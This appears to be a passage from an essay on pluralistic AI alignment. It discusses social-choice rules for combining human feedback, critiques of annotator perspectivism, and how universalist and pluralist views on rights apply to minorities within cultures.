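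The theorem means that developers must still choose a rule, however much the mathematics improves, but it doesn't make every rule equally bad or show that circles are common. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) therefore proposes using the field's methods to decide whom to ask, what kind of feedback to collect, and how to combine it.

A maximal lottery handles a circle by choosing at random, with probabilities set so that no other answer, or mixture of answers, would beat its choice on average. In the circle, each answer gets a probability of one third. If one answer beats all the others, as "take her in" does in the four-way example, the lottery always picks it. Halpern and colleagues report that, when annotators' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula and nobody knows who made which choice, a maximal lottery has essentially the best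 possible worst-case guarantee on average utility. On matters of safety, however, it has the same drawback as distributional pluralism.

### Objections to perspectivism

Perspectivists reason that subjective questions have no single correct label, so a model should reflect every annotator's judgment. Critics have attacked each step.

**Some disagreements have a right answer.** *What Does Perspectivism Mean?* (Valette, 2024) argues that perspectivism confuses sincerity with truth. A label shows what the annotator honestly thinks, which is a fact about the annotator, not the text. Valette warns that the approach could lead to the view that all truths are equal.

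Cabitza and colleagues reply, in effect, that the majority's label isn't the truth either. In a study they describe, 13 radiologists diagnosed 427 images, and none agreed with the majority in more than 89% of cases. The result shows that a merged label can hide uncertainty, even among experts. But the majority may still have been more accurate than any one radiologist, and the patient's condition didn't depend on anyone's perspective. Keeping all 13 diagnoses makes sense as a record of doubt. Cabitza and colleagues list separating subjectivity from error as an open problem, and ask when it is possible.

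*The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* suggests that developers place each task on a scale from democratic to expert-driven. Medical labels need annotators with medical training, whereas everyone in a community should have a say in its norms. Expertise can include experience, so people often targeted by an insult may understand it better than most annotators.

**Some minority views endorse harm to others.** Cabitza and colleagues want to give a voice to people with minority views and to those whom group discussions intimidate. That is a good reason to keep the labels of people targeted by hate speech. But people who enjoy hate speech may also be a minority, so the argument applies equally to them. Statistical filters don't solve this problem because they remove rare views whether or not they are harmful.

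A developer therefore needs to set limits on acceptable labels before counting votes. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* gives the example of a painting of a bird, which annotators could reasonably label "painting" or "bird" but not "cat". For hate speech, researchers often leave such limits unstated, which makes them hard to challenge even when they are unfair. A published rule such as "no answer may encourage violence" at least gives critics something specific to dispute.

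**Labeling people by group can stereotype them.** Demographic traits explain little of the disagreement in most datasets, so a model that relies on them will often be wrong about individuals. Valette adds that perspectivism makes discrimination visible and measurable without fighting it. That is true, but measuring it is a necessary first step. Without group data, nobody could have found that merged labels match White annotators' judgments more closely than those of other annotators. Developers can use such data to check which groups a model serves badly without using it to guess what a particular user thinks.

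Annotators never agreed to make rules, and people judge differently when they know that a judgment has consequences. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* describes an experiment in which annotators were less willing to say that an outfit broke a dress code than to say that it matched the description on which the code was based. Similarly, someone who calls a comment "toxic" for a research dataset might not vote to delete it.

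Valette's strongest criticism is that annotation remains repetitive, badly paid production-line work. The perspectivists' manifesto mentions the low pay only in a footnote. If annotators' subjective reactions matter, so does whether they are tired, hungry or worried. Valette would replace much of this work with slower, better-paid analysis of whole texts.

These are good reasons to tell annotators how their labels will be used and to pay them properly. But they aren't reasons to prefer majority labels, which also turn the same tired workers' judgments into rules and hide how many workers disagreed.

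Before combining votes, developers can also check whether the preferences conflict. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* points out that if one annotator picks an answer because it is concise and another picks a different one because it avoids discrimination, a new answer could satisfy both. No answer can satisfy both sides when one group objects to another group's rights.

### Minorities within cultures

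Suppose 80% of people in some country consider homosexuality unacceptable. A 19-year-old there writes, "I think I'm gay. How can I change?" A chatbot that followed local opinion would help them try to change. Even if the model could predict that opinion perfectly, the prediction wouldn't settle whether it should help.

Universalists hold that people have certain rights wherever they live, and that a majority can't vote those rights away. Rights exist largely to protect people who would lose such a vote. It would also be arbitrary to tell the 19-year-old that they are sick on one side of a border and healthy on the other. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948 with no votes against and eight abstentions, gives this position a basis outside any one company's opinions.

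It is hard to decide which rights belong on the list and who should interpret them. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights doesn't mention sexual orientation, so a developer who applies it to that subject is already interpreting it. In 1947, while it was being drafted, the American Anthropological Association warned that it might express only the values of Western Europe and America. A company has even less authority to speak for humanity than the United Nations does, and it could mistake its own culture's preferences for rights. Most chatbots already lean towards secular and self-expression values, but a chatbot that advises a user to take in their mother doesn't threaten anyone's rights.

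Pluralists believe that people should be able to live by their own norms, and that outsiders have often imposed theirs by force. Bravansky and colleagues draw on cultural relativism, the view that values depend on their context. To a pluralist, a foreign company that overrides local norms is exercising power over people who can't vote it out.

This doesn't commit pluralists to following the local majority. They claim that how people come to hold their values depends on context, which doesn't imply that the most common values should govern everyone nearby. The 19-year-old belongs to the culture too. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a model can reproduce what is presented as a country's dominant norm while overlooking substantial disagreement within the country. In *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), the philosopher Will Kymlicka distinguishes between a group's claim to be protected from the wider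 society and its claim to restrict its own members. A pluralist can accept the claim to protection and still reject the claim to restrict members.

The same problem then arises within smaller groups. A religious minority may deserve protection from the national majority and still deny its own daughters an education. To help the daughters, a pluralist needs some protection that belongs to each person, such as a right to leave, which looks much like a universal right. But universalists need local knowledge, because advice to come out to one's family may help a user in Amsterdam and endanger a user in another country.

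In practice, the two sides can agree about many requests. If the 19-year-old asks what the law says or whom it is safe to tell, both would want the chatbot to give an accurate local answer. Both could also want it to refuse to help a neighbor list the gay residents. The universalist could object because the list threatens the residents' rights, and the pluralist because the residents are members of the community too.

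Universalists and pluralists are more likely to disagree about general rules, such as whether a platform should remove a sermon that condemns same-sex relationships but doesn't call for violence. A universalist would apply the same test in every country, weighing the preacher's freedom of religion against the harm to gay people. A pluralist would let people in each country set the rule, as long as gay people there have a real say.

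Preserving annotator disagreement is least likely to help where local minorities are most at risk. Raters in D3CODE disagreed about a tweet praising Uganda's fight against homosexuality, but their votes don't show how gay Ugandans would have judged it. Recruiting gay Ugandans openly could expose them to arrest, and if they took part without saying they were gay, their ratings couldn't be told apart from those of other dissenters. Working with local organizations they already trust may be the only safe way to ask them.
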